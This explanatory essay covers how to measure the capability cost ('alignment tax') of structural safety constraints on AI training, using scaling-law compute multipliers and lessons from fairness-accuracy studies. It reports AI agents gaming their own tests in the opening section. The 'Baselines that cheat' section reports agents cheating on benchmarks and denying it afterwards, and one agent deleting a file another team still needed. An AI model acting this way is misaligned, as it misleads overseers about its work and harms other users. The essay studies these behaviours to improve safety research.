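# Estimating the capability cost of structural safety constraints on AI training

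## What is a structural safety constraint, and in what sense does it cost anything?

A structural safety constraint is a restriction on the process that trains an AI system, meant to make the finished system safer. It can restrict the training objective, which data reaches which parts of the system, or the system's internal design. Such a constraint usually reduces capability or requires extra spending, which researchers call the alignment tax or the safety tax.

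A developer training an AI agent to write software can set it a long task, let it write both the program and the program's tests, and reward every step if the program passes at the end. The agent may then learn to write tests so easy that almost any program passes them. Alternatively, an overseer can judge each step as the agent takes it, by how useful the step looks for the rest of the job. Later results don't affect that step's reward, so the agent earns nothing extra for writing easy tests.

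Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this step-by-step scheme in *MONA* (2025). They concede that the agent will also fail to learn good strategies that the overseer cannot follow. Their example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer scoring moves one at a time would probably have marked it down.

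### Training, reward and scaling

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, is a language model with 175 billion weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss on that token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p = 1/2 and 1.39 when p = 1/4. After each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Developers first train the model on a huge body of general text (pretraining) and then on smaller, chosen datasets (fine-tuning).

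Reinforcement learning works from a score instead of a text to predict. The model acts, a person or a program returns a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Ordinarily an action also gets credit for rewards that arrive later. At step i, training tries to maximise the expected value of

r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + …

where r(i) is the reward at step i and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later rewards fade. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its face value. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward remains, and the training is myopic. The number of future steps whose reward can reinforce the present action is the optimisation horizon.

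Scoring every step does not by itself shorten that horizon. If training still adds up the step scores over the whole task, an early step gets credit for what it made possible later, and the problem of the agent with the easy tests returns. The field has not moved toward short horizons either. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) describes how developers of reasoning models adopted "verifiable rewards", in which a simple fixed rule, such as running the code, checks the final result. This became a prevailing method after the model DeepSeek-R1 showed how well it works. A developer who gave up outcome rewards would therefore lose a method that currently works.

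Writing easy tests is a case of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not want. It happens because the reward is only a stand-in for what the designer wants, and a better optimiser will find more of the cases where the two differ.

Two more ideas come from the study of trade-offs and of scale. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data or its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training). A common form is

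L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where C is compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and the other term is the reducible loss. If α were 0.05, a value chosen here only for illustration, doubling the compute would remove about 3.4% of the reducible loss. Returns that slow mean that even a small gap in loss can take a lot of compute to close. Developers fit such formulas on small models to plan large ones, and the same procedure might in principle forecast what a constraint will cost at a size nobody has trained yet.

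A frontier, or Pareto frontier, is the set of best available combinations of two things people want. A training method lies on the frontier between safety and capability if no other known method beats it on one without losing on the other. If a method lies inside the frontier, a developer can improve its safety or capability without giving up any of the other. A clumsy implementation of a safety constraint therefore makes the constraint appear to reduce capability more than it has to. Farquhar and colleagues draw their frontier between an agent's capacity for new and excellent strategies and the strength of the evidence that its actions are beneficial. The strength of that evidence, which is their safety axis, is harder to quantify than a benchmark score.

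### Restricting the process or training the behaviour

Most safety work on language models so far is behavioural. In refusal training, developers collect harmful requests, pair each one with a refusal, and fine-tune the model to produce the refusals. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a broader example, InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers to prompts, giving some 13,000 examples for fine-tuning. They then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate "reward model" to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts to train GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

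Apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, that procedure sets few limits on how the network comes to give the preferred answers. It depends on the contractors, or the reward model standing in for them, being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. A structural constraint removes an incentive or a means for bad behaviour, whether or not anyone can spot that behaviour. This is its main attraction for people who worry about systems more capable than their overseers. But each constraint addresses only the problem it was designed for. Step-by-step approval, for example, doesn't prevent a single bad step that looks good, so a developer would want behavioural training as well.

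Proposals for structural constraints fall into five main kinds. A short optimisation horizon stops distant rewards from reinforcing present actions. Restrictions on data or gradients keep some material out of training, or let it change only certain weights. An interpretable architecture is made of parts whose workings people can inspect. Readable reasoning keeps the model's intermediate steps in text that people can follow. Privacy noise added to the gradients limits how much any one training example can change the finished model.

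The boundary is slightly blurry. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also restricts gradients. Its method removes from each ordinary safety fine-tuning update the component that lies along directions important for general ability, using a small sample of general data to estimate those directions. This changes the training process, so the method is structural in that sense. But its purpose is to protect capability, so it belongs with the remedies for a safety tax rather than the constraints that cause one.

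### Why a restriction should cost anything

There is a simple argument that a constraint can never help. Let Π be the set of all models that a training run could produce, let Π′ be the smaller set that the constraint still allows, and let R(π) be the reward that model π earns. The best member of a smaller set cannot beat the best member of the larger set that contains it:

max R(π) over Π′ ≤ max R(π) over Π

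Farquhar and colleagues accept this for their own method, which will "almost by definition" earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning.

The inequality is correct but proves rather little. It compares perfect optimisers, while real training stops well short of the best possible model, and a restriction sometimes leads training to a better model than it would otherwise have found. The inequality also concerns only R, the measured reward. The agent that writes easy tests earns more measured reward than its constrained counterpart but may well write worse programs, so a comparison on reward could show a loss even though the constraint improved the programs. Even where the inequality applies, it gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Experiments are needed to find out whether a constraint reduces a system's capability by a thousandth or by most of it.

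### How the term "alignment tax" arose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described the idea in 2017, before the phrase was in use, on a page that the Alignment Forum now hosts. He argued that a careful project to build an aligned advanced AI would need at least 50% more time than a project cutting every corner, or two years more, whichever is less. "Aligned" roughly means that the system tries to do what people want of it. He assumed that both projects had the same ideas and similar computing resources. His argument rested mostly on analogy with other engineering where failure is unacceptable: space probes, secure operating systems, and NASA software that cost a hundred times the usual amount per line. The estimate was a guess about labour and calendar time and wasn't based on measurement.

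Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, used the term "alignment tax" in a talk at the 2019 Effective Altruism Global conference. He posted the slides online as paulfchristiano (2019), *AI alignment landscape*, and the talk also appeared in print as Christiano (2020), *Current work in AI alignment*. In a comment on the 2019 post, the researcher Rohin Shah defined the term as the extra technical cost of safety. Christiano was interested in what to do about the tax, and the EA Forum wiki entry *Alignment tax* describes two approaches. People can help get the tax paid, by persuading developers or helping them coordinate, or they can do research that reduces it. The LessWrong wiki entry, also called *Alignment tax*, describes the extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, while at the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness and the choice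 is between an unaligned system and none.

The first measurements of the alignment tax narrowed the term to a change in test scores. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) ran standard tests on language models with and without a long prompt of exemplary conversations. The prompt slightly lowered accuracy at every model size on Lambada, a test of predicting words in passages of text. On two programming tests, it lowered the small models' scores and raised those of the largest.

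A few months later Ouyang and colleagues used the term for drops in InstructGPT's scores on public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of the original pretraining objective into the reinforcement learning made these drops smaller on every dataset. The model then beat GPT-3 on one of them, HellaSwag, but still trailed it on two reading tests and on translation. The contractors preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Whether the training made the model worse or much better therefore depends on whether it is judged by benchmark scores or by people's preferences among its answers.

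By 2026, Sun and colleagues had defined the tax, in the narrow sense, as a model's score on a general test suite before safety training minus its score after. This is easy to apply to fine-tuning, because the same model can be tested before and after. When a constraint operates from the start of training, there is no earlier model to test, so the comparison needs a second model, trained without the constraint on the same data and with the same compute and tuning effort. Ouyang and colleagues present their InstructGPT results as evidence that RLHF is a low-tax technique, but those results come from a light adjustment to a finished model. They provide little evidence about what happens when a constraint applies while the model is acquiring its abilities.

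### Four different costs

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguished training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. A proposal can pass one test and fail the other. Reinforcement learning in a rich simulated world might yield a very capable agent but be prohibitively expensive to run. Training a model to imitate people who break hard questions into easier ones might be affordable but still fall short if some problems need insights that no such breakdown can reproduce.

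For measurement even this division is too coarse, because people use "tax" for at least four different things.

Move 37 illustrates lower peak capability. However long it trains, the constrained system cannot do something that the unconstrained one can. This is a matter of performance competitiveness.

A constraint can also increase the compute needed to train a system to the same level of capability. InstructGPT's safety training added little compute. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the supervised fine-tuning of their largest model and 60 for the reinforcement learning, which together are under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine doing 10^15 operations a second completes in a day. A constraint on pretraining itself would apply to the 3,640, and if it made learning even 10% less efficient, it would add several times as much compute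 as InstructGPT's entire safety training.

Extra inference compute adds to the cost of every use of the system after training ends. Askell and colleagues used a 4,600-word prompt, which took up more than half of their models' context window in every conversation. External filters also affect every use, because checking each answer adds delay. For a product with a billion users, these burdens may matter more than the cost of training. They fit better under performance competitiveness, since they make the finished system slower or more expensive to use.

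Engineering and labelling effort is the hardest of the four to plot. InstructGPT needed 40 contractors. Step-by-step approval could need far more judgement, because the overseer has to assess every step of a fifty-step task, while an outcome reward needs only one automatic run of the tests. A trained model can replace the human overseer, but someone has to build and check it. Yudkowsky's 50% also belongs here, and since it is a claim about calendar time, spending more money may not recover the lost time.

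Developers can often exchange one of these costs for another. Askell and colleagues replaced their long prompt by fine-tuning the model to answer as it would have with the prompt. That turned a cost on every use into a one-time training cost. Slight quality was lost, and contractors preferred the version with the real prompt about 53% of the time. Lost peak capability can't be exchanged this way, because if the overseer cannot see why a move is good, more compute will only make the agent better at finding moves the overseer likes.

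## How is the cost measured, and in what units?

Extra training compute is the easiest of the four costs to express as a single number, because scaling laws already relate compute to loss. Researchers train some models with the constraint and some without it, then work out how much compute an unconstrained model would have needed to reach the constrained model's loss. Dividing the constrained model's compute by this amount gives the compute multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means the constraint requires no extra compute, and a multiplier of 2 means it doubles the compute needed to reach the same loss.

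### Matching a constrained model to a baseline

The researcher first fixes a safety target, because most constraints come in different strengths. A filter can discard more text or less, and an optimisation horizon can be one step or ten. The cost of filtering therefore depends on what the filter has to achieve, such as a minimum error rate on questions about dangerous subjects.

The next step is to train constrained and unconstrained models at several sizes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights to test a filter that removes medical text from the pretraining data token by token. Their models were compute-optimal, meaning that for each compute budget they chose the balance of model size and data that should give the lowest loss. Otherwise, a gap between two models might come from a poor balance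 in one of them rather than from the constraint.

Each constrained model needs a matched baseline, which is an unconstrained model trained with the same data, compute and tuning effort. Matching the data is difficult when the constraint removes some of it. If a filter discards a tenth of the text, the constrained run can either stop early or train on fresh text until it has used the full compute budget. Fresh text gives the fairer comparison where text is plentiful. A developer who has nearly run out of good text should let the run stop early, since the missing text is then part of the capability cost.

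The researcher then measures every model's loss on held-out text, which none of them saw in training. If the constraint deliberately removes some knowledge, the held-out text has to cover what the model should still know. Rathi and Radford used biology articles to check for damage to a neighbouring subject, and papers from other sciences and philosophy for everything else.

Finally, the researcher plots the baselines' loss against their compute on logarithmic axes and fits a curve or joins the points with straight lines, as Rathi and Radford did. For each constrained model, the researcher reads off the compute at which the baseline curve has the same loss. If a constrained model used 10^20 operations and the baseline reaches the same loss with 6.7 × 10^19, the multiplier is 10^20 / (6.7 × 10^19), or 1.49. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) express the cost of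 their method, which confines unwanted knowledge to a removable part of the network, as a 6% slowdown in learning general knowledge.

The total should include any compute the constraint uses. A filter needs a classifier to label the text, and Sun and colleagues' gradient method needs extra gradient calculations at regular intervals. If this work adds 5% to training compute, a multiplier of 1.49 becomes 1.49 × 1.05, or about 1.56.

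### From a gap in loss to a compute multiplier

If the baseline follows the scaling law L(C) = E + A·C^(−α), the same answer comes from a short calculation. Suppose that at the same compute the constrained model's reducible loss is higher by a fraction d:

L′(C) = E + (1 + d)·A·C^(−α)

To match the baseline, the constrained model needs m times the compute, where

(1 + d)·A·(m·C)^(−α) = A·C^(−α)

A and C cancel, which leaves m^α = 1 + d, and so

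m = (1 + d)^(1/α)

If d is 2% and α is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.02^20, or 1.49. If α is 0.1, it is 1.02^10, or 1.22. The table gives the multiplier for some other gaps.

| Increase in reducible loss (d) | Multiplier at α = 0.05 | Multiplier at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 1% | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| 2% | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| 5% | 2.65 | 1.63 |
| 10% | 6.73 | 2.59 |

Closing even a small gap takes a lot of compute because returns to compute diminish so fast. At α = 0.05, an unconstrained developer needs about 49% more compute to cut reducible loss by 2%, so a constraint that raises it by 2% cancels the benefit of that extra compute. But users may hardly notice a 2% difference, so a developer could keep its original compute budget and release a very slightly weaker model.

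The percentage has to refer to reducible loss, not total loss. Suppose a model's total loss is 2.00 and E is 1.70. The reducible loss is then 0.30, and 2% of that is 0.006. The same gap is only 0.3% of the total loss, and putting 0.3% into the formula would give a multiplier of 1.06 instead of 1.49.

Nobody observes E directly, and estimates of it from small models are rather uncertain. Within the range of sizes tested this does surprisingly little harm. For small gaps, the multiplier is approximately

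m ≈ exp(ΔL / s)

where ΔL is the gap in loss and s is the steepness of the baseline curve, meaning how much loss falls per unit of ln C. In the scaling law, s equals α times the reducible loss. A researcher who wrongly put E at 1.50 would also have to fit a smaller α, about 0.03, to keep the curve equally steep at the same point. The multiplier would again come out at 1.49. The two fitted curves only separate at sizes that nobody has tested, which is a problem for forecasting.

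The formula also assumes that the constraint leaves E and α unchanged. If it changes α, the multiplier will depend on the size of the model. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of the same effect for improvements in training, in which a technique might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25. If the constraint raises E, there is something the constrained model can never learn, and a large enough baseline will reach a loss that the constrained model cannot match with any amount of compute. Researchers who publish a multiplier should therefore always state the size at which they measured it.

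### Benchmark points, inference cost and years behind

Benchmark points are more familiar than multipliers and closer to what customers want, but a point doesn't represent a fixed change in ability. A fall from 90% to 88% on a test may reflect a much bigger or smaller change than a fall from 50% to 48%, so a two-point drop is hard to interpret without knowing the test and the starting score.

Combining many tests helps somewhat. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. Epoch AI has also combined the trend in these scores with data on training compute to estimate how much of the gain came from more compute and how much from better software. A researcher could use such an estimate to convert a drop in index points into an approximate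 compute multiplier. Errors in either dataset would carry over into the result, so measuring loss directly is better where possible.

Inference compute needs its own multiplier. Suppose a developer expects to use k times as much compute answering users as training the model. With a training multiplier of m₁ and an inference multiplier of m₂, total compute rises from 1 + k to m₁ + k·m₂, in units of the original training run. If k is 2, a 10% increase in compute per answer adds as much to the total as a 20% increase in training compute. Raising one multiplier can also make the other look smaller. A model that reasons in text before answering can often make up for some weakness by reasoning for longer, so a fair test gives the constrained model and the baseline the same compute budget per answer.

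For a developer in a race, the natural unit is time. If the compute available to developers, adjusted for better software, grows by a factor g each year, a multiplier of m puts a developer ln m / ln g years behind. With g = 4, chosen only for illustration, a multiplier of 1.49 is a delay of about three and a half months. Of these units, only time can also include engineering work, such as the extra 50% that Yudkowsky guessed at.

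An estimate in months of delay is only valid for the period in which it was made, because the pace of AI progress changes. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its pretrained models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A constraint that added 0.01 to the loss would have put OpenAI five and a half months behind at the old rate, but only about three weeks behind at the new one. Progress on benchmarks has also sped up, though by less. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024.

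### How an estimate goes wrong

Unequal tuning can make the estimate too high or too low. Developers have spent years finding settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights), that suit ordinary training. Those settings may suit constrained training badly, in which case a researcher who reuses them will overstate the cost. A researcher who invented a constraint and wants it to look good may instead understate the cost, by tuning the constrained model carefully and leaving the baseline on its default settings. Unequally tuned baselines have caused a lot of trouble in studies of fairness in machine learning. The remedy is to give both models the same number of trial runs and report that number.

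Sun and colleagues list optimizer settings, the choice of data and benchmarks, and refusal calibration among the things that can contribute to a measured alignment tax. A model that refuses too readily will turn down some harmless test questions and get no marks for them, even if it could have answered them correctly. This makes the model less useful, but a developer can fix it by adjusting the refusals, without giving up the constraint.

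A benchmark can measure a drop in capability only if the models score in its middle range. The best models now score above that range on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. Near that ceiling, a constraint could do considerable damage to a model's capability but lower its score by only a point. On medical exams, Rathi and Radford's smaller baseline models scored too low to show whether the filter had any effect, so they gave those exams only to their largest models and used loss for the rest.

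Random variation is another source of error. Each training run has a seed, a number that sets the random starting weights and usually the order of the data. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds end with slightly different losses. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.5% of reducible loss (an invented figure). The gap between one constrained run and one baseline run would then have a standard deviation of about 0.7%, which at α = 0.05 is an error of around 15% in the multiplier. A true multiplier of 1.06, which Shilov and colleagues report, corresponds to a gap of only 0.3%. Distinguishing that gap from zero with the usual statistical confidence would take about 24 runs of each kind, which few people can afford at large sizes. Using the same seeds and data order for both models should remove some of the variation, and fitting one curve through models of many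 sizes also reduces it.

Comparing constraints at unequal levels of safety makes the weaker ones look less damaging to capability. If one research group filters lightly and another heavily, the difference in lost capability may not show whose filter is better. Rathi and Radford therefore varied the share of tokens they removed between 3% and 50%, retrained a 521-million-weight model each time, and compared filters that did equal damage to medical knowledge. The measure of safety can also mislead. After Shilov and colleagues delete part of a network, the model may assign some words such tiny probabilities that its loss on the unwanted subject looks very high, even if much of the knowledge survives. In their experiments on removing a language, they therefore fitted a small correction to the model's outputs before measuring the loss.

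#### Baselines that cheat

Cheating inflates a baseline's score, as when an agent writes easy tests for itself, so the better a constraint prevents reward hacking, the more it will seem to cost. How much this matters depends heavily on the baseline. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while two Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%, as Faisal reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one case Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team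 was still using.

These rates don't show how much cheating inflates benchmark scores, since Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to test for cheating and other tasks may offer fewer chances. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, gives a more direct estimate based on an audit of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, and some individual scores were up to five times too high.

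Suppose an unconstrained baseline had those averages, and a constrained model that never cheats passed 25% of the tasks. The constraint would appear to lower the pass rate by 16.5 points. Excluding the baseline's cheated passes would shrink the gap to 1.1 points. The true figure is probably between the two, because the baseline might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. The cleanest remedy is to remove the shortcuts and rerun both models.

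Telling models not to cheat is a poor substitute for closing the loopholes. The strictest prompt in Dreadnode's study reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still got some of their passes by cheating. Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated isn't reliable either, so someone has to read the transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) that most of them would not admit to cheating.

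### The dispute over loss as a yardstick

All of this relies on loss as a measure of capability, and in late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how much to trust it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI developers adopt perplexity as a common measure of progress. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss. Pachocki regards most of modern AI as a way of using the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of data. He suggested that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

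Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is "an excellent research tool" and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Perplexity is calculated from that loss, so it leaves out much of what makes current models capable.

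There is fairly strong evidence that pretraining loss alone doesn't determine a model's capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). These scores come from Anthropic's internal capability index, so they depend partly on its choice of tests. Public data also support the claim. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch index still rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

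Kaplan also objects that developers could easily game a limit on loss by changing their training to raise the loss without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so would predict ordinary text badly. The same thing could happen by accident in a study of a constraint. If the constraint worsens predictions that no useful task depends on, the compute multiplier will exaggerate its capability cost.

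Some of the other objections matter less when comparing a constrained model with its matched baseline. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. A passage with a total loss of 1,000 has a loss of 1.0 per token if it contains 1,000 tokens and 0.8 if it contains 1,250. This distorts comparisons between companies, but a constrained model and its baseline normally divide text the same way.

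So loss remains a reasonable measure for constraints on pretraining, such as filters and restrictions on gradients, provided that researchers also test the largest models on real tasks. It cannot measure the cost of a constraint on reinforcement learning. An agent trained with step-by-step approval and one trained with ordinary outcome rewards can start from the same pretrained model, so their pretraining loss is identical even if only one of them could ever find a move like AlphaGo's Move 37. To measure that cost, researchers have to plot task success against the compute used for reinforcement learning and find where the baseline matches the constrained agent. They can still calculate a multiplier from this comparison, but ceilings, refusals and cheating can distort it.

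## What do fairness-accuracy studies teach about drawing the frontier?

For more than a decade, researchers who study fairness in machine learning have measured how much accuracy a model loses when it has to meet a fairness constraint. They usually work with a classifier, a model that sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who won't. The classifier gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the lender approves everyone above some threshold. If this leads to more mistakes about one group than another, the designer can require more equal treatment. Researchers vary how strict that requirement is and plot the accuracy at each setting. The best points form a frontier, like the one between safety and capability.

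### An example with two groups

One common requirement is equal opportunity. Let Y = 1 if an applicant would repay, Ŷ = 1 if the lender approves the loan, and S be the applicant's group. Equal opportunity with slack r requires that, for any two groups a and b,

|P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = b)| ≤ r

Each probability is a group's true positive rate, the share of its good borrowers who get a loan. Setting r to 0 requires exact equality, and setting it to 1 removes the constraint. Equalised odds is stricter because it also applies the same limit to applicants who would default (Y = 0).

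Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups, and half of each group would repay. In group A, 50 applicants score 0.9 and 50 score 0.1. The scores are accurate probabilities of repayment, so 45 of the first 50 and 5 of the rest would repay. Group B's scores are less informative, with 30 applicants at 0.9, 45 at 0.4 and 25 at 0.2, of whom 27, 18 and 5 would repay.

A threshold of 0.5 gives the highest accuracy, 82%, with 10 mistakes in group A and 26 in group B. But the lender then approves 90% of group A's good borrowers and only 54% of group B's. Approving a random selection of the group B applicants who score 0.4 closes this gap with the least loss of accuracy.

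| Largest gap allowed (r) | Group B applicants approved at score 0.4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0 of 45 | 82.0% |
| 0.24 | 15 of 45 | 80.5% |
| 0.12 | 30 of 45 | 79.0% |
| 0 | 45 of 45 | 77.5% |

Full equal opportunity therefore lowers accuracy by 4.5 points. It also means lending to 30 of the 50 people in group B who would default, against 5 of 50 in group A, which badly violates equalised odds. The most accurate way to satisfy equalised odds exactly is to go back to the 0.5 threshold for group B and turn down 20 of group A's 50 best applicants at random. Accuracy is then 74%, which is 8 points lower than the same scores give without a fairness constraint.

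### Unprocessing

Postprocessing means setting a separate threshold for each group after training. Moritz Hardt and two colleagues proposed it for equalised odds in 2016, and hundreds of later papers claimed to do better by changing the training data or the training algorithm. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue that two errors distorted these comparisons.

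The first error was to compare methods at different levels of strictness. Suppose a new method reaches 80.5% accuracy in the loan example with a gap of 24 points, and its inventor compares it with postprocessing at a gap of zero, which reaches 77.5%. The new method looks 3 points better, but both methods lie on the same frontier. This mistake was easy to make because popular software could postprocess only to exact equality.

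The second error was to compare methods that started from different models. Suppose the new method uses a model that would reach 85% accuracy without any constraint, and it reaches 79% at a gap of zero. It beats postprocessing's 77.5%, but the constraint lowers its accuracy by 6 points, compared with 4.5 for postprocessing.

Unprocessing deals with both errors. The researcher takes a model trained under a fairness constraint, keeps its scores, and resets each group's threshold to the value that maximizes accuracy. This recovers the unconstrained model implicit in the constrained one. They can then compare the unconstrained versions directly, or postprocess them all to the same r.

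Cruz and Hardt tested 20 kinds of model: four ordinary learning algorithms, alone and in various combinations with five fairness methods. They trained each kind with 50 random choices of settings on each of 11 tasks, using US census data and a medical survey, which gave 1,000 models per task. On each task they unprocessed every model, picked the most accurate, and postprocessed it to every level of strictness in steps of 0.01. On held-out data, that model matched or beat all the others at every level, within the margin of error.

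Hardt had helped invent the winning postprocessing method, but the test hardly favoured it. The rival methods got an extensive search for good settings, and postprocessing has none to tune. On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method. That training helped by producing better scores, not by achieving fairness while giving up less accuracy. Some fairness methods also beat ordinary training on accuracy. Cruz and Hardt suggest compute as one possible reason, because two of the methods took ten to a hundred times as long to train. If so, the baseline was not matched for compute.

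The result covers only tabular data, where ordinary algorithms probably get close to the best possible scores. In theory, postprocessing should do well under those conditions, and there are known counterexamples outside them. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) also found that postprocessing gave the best trade-offs on synthetic data designed to protect privacy, though one of the three postprocessing methods it tested was unreliable.

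Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove in *Fairness vs Performance* that, for a wide range of fairness measures, the best decision rules are thresholds set separately for each group. The position of the frontier depends on the population, the decision-maker's values and the chosen measure of fairness, but not on the training method. Some of these optimal rules favour people with a lower chance of success over people in the same group with a higher one, so a point on the frontier isn't necessarily one that anybody should choose.

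*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the frontier without training a classifier. It starts from the probability that each person belongs in the positive class. If an applicant has a 40% chance of repaying, even the best possible classifier will be wrong about such people 40% of the time. Averaging these unavoidable errors gives the lowest possible error rate, which is 18% in the loan example. The paper then extends the calculation to find the lowest error rate at each level of unfairness. If a trained model's error rate is higher, the excess comes from the method, not the constraint.

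Any frontier drawn from limited data is uncertain. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, show that sampling error can raise one group's error rate while lowering the other's, even when the overall loss barely changes. Their bound on the sampling error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of each group's sample size, so halving the bound takes about four times as much data.

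### Near-zero costs in public policy

The trade-off is large in the loan example because group B's scores are so uninformative. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found much smaller trade-offs in four more realistic problems. Each involved a programme that could help only a limited number of cases. A mental health service in Kansas could reach 500 people at risk of going to jail, and a scheme in El Salvador could help 10,000 students at risk of dropping out of school. The other two programmes were housing inspections in California and crowdfunding for American classrooms.

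Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of selected cases that had the problem, and fairness by comparing true positive rates. Before any correction, the models' true positive rate in Kansas was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity in El Salvador was as high as 250%. They chose thresholds for each group using data from one period and tested them on data from a later one. This greatly reduced the disparities, and accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four problems. The tests used historical records, and the crowdfunding project had no partner organisation that planned to use the model.

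They suggest that accuracy fell little because the programmes were small. When a programme can help only a few people, many of those just below the cut-off are also good candidates, so replacing some people from one group with people from the other loses little accuracy. They expect larger losses in programmes that reach more people, or where the data are much less predictive for one group, as in the loan example.

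The measured loss also depends on how far the unconstrained model is from satisfying the constraint. When Cruz and Hardt reduced the number of racial groups from four to two, the best unconstrained models on two census tasks already had gaps below 0.01, so almost any fairness method would appear to preserve accuracy on those tasks. Correcting a model that is already nearly fair can even make it less fair. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, found that postprocessing widened the gap in three of the four cases where the gap started below 0.05. Similarly, a safety constraint may appear to reduce capability very little on tasks where the unconstrained model would rarely misbehave, but this would be weak evidence about the capability loss on other tasks.

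### When the yardstick is biased

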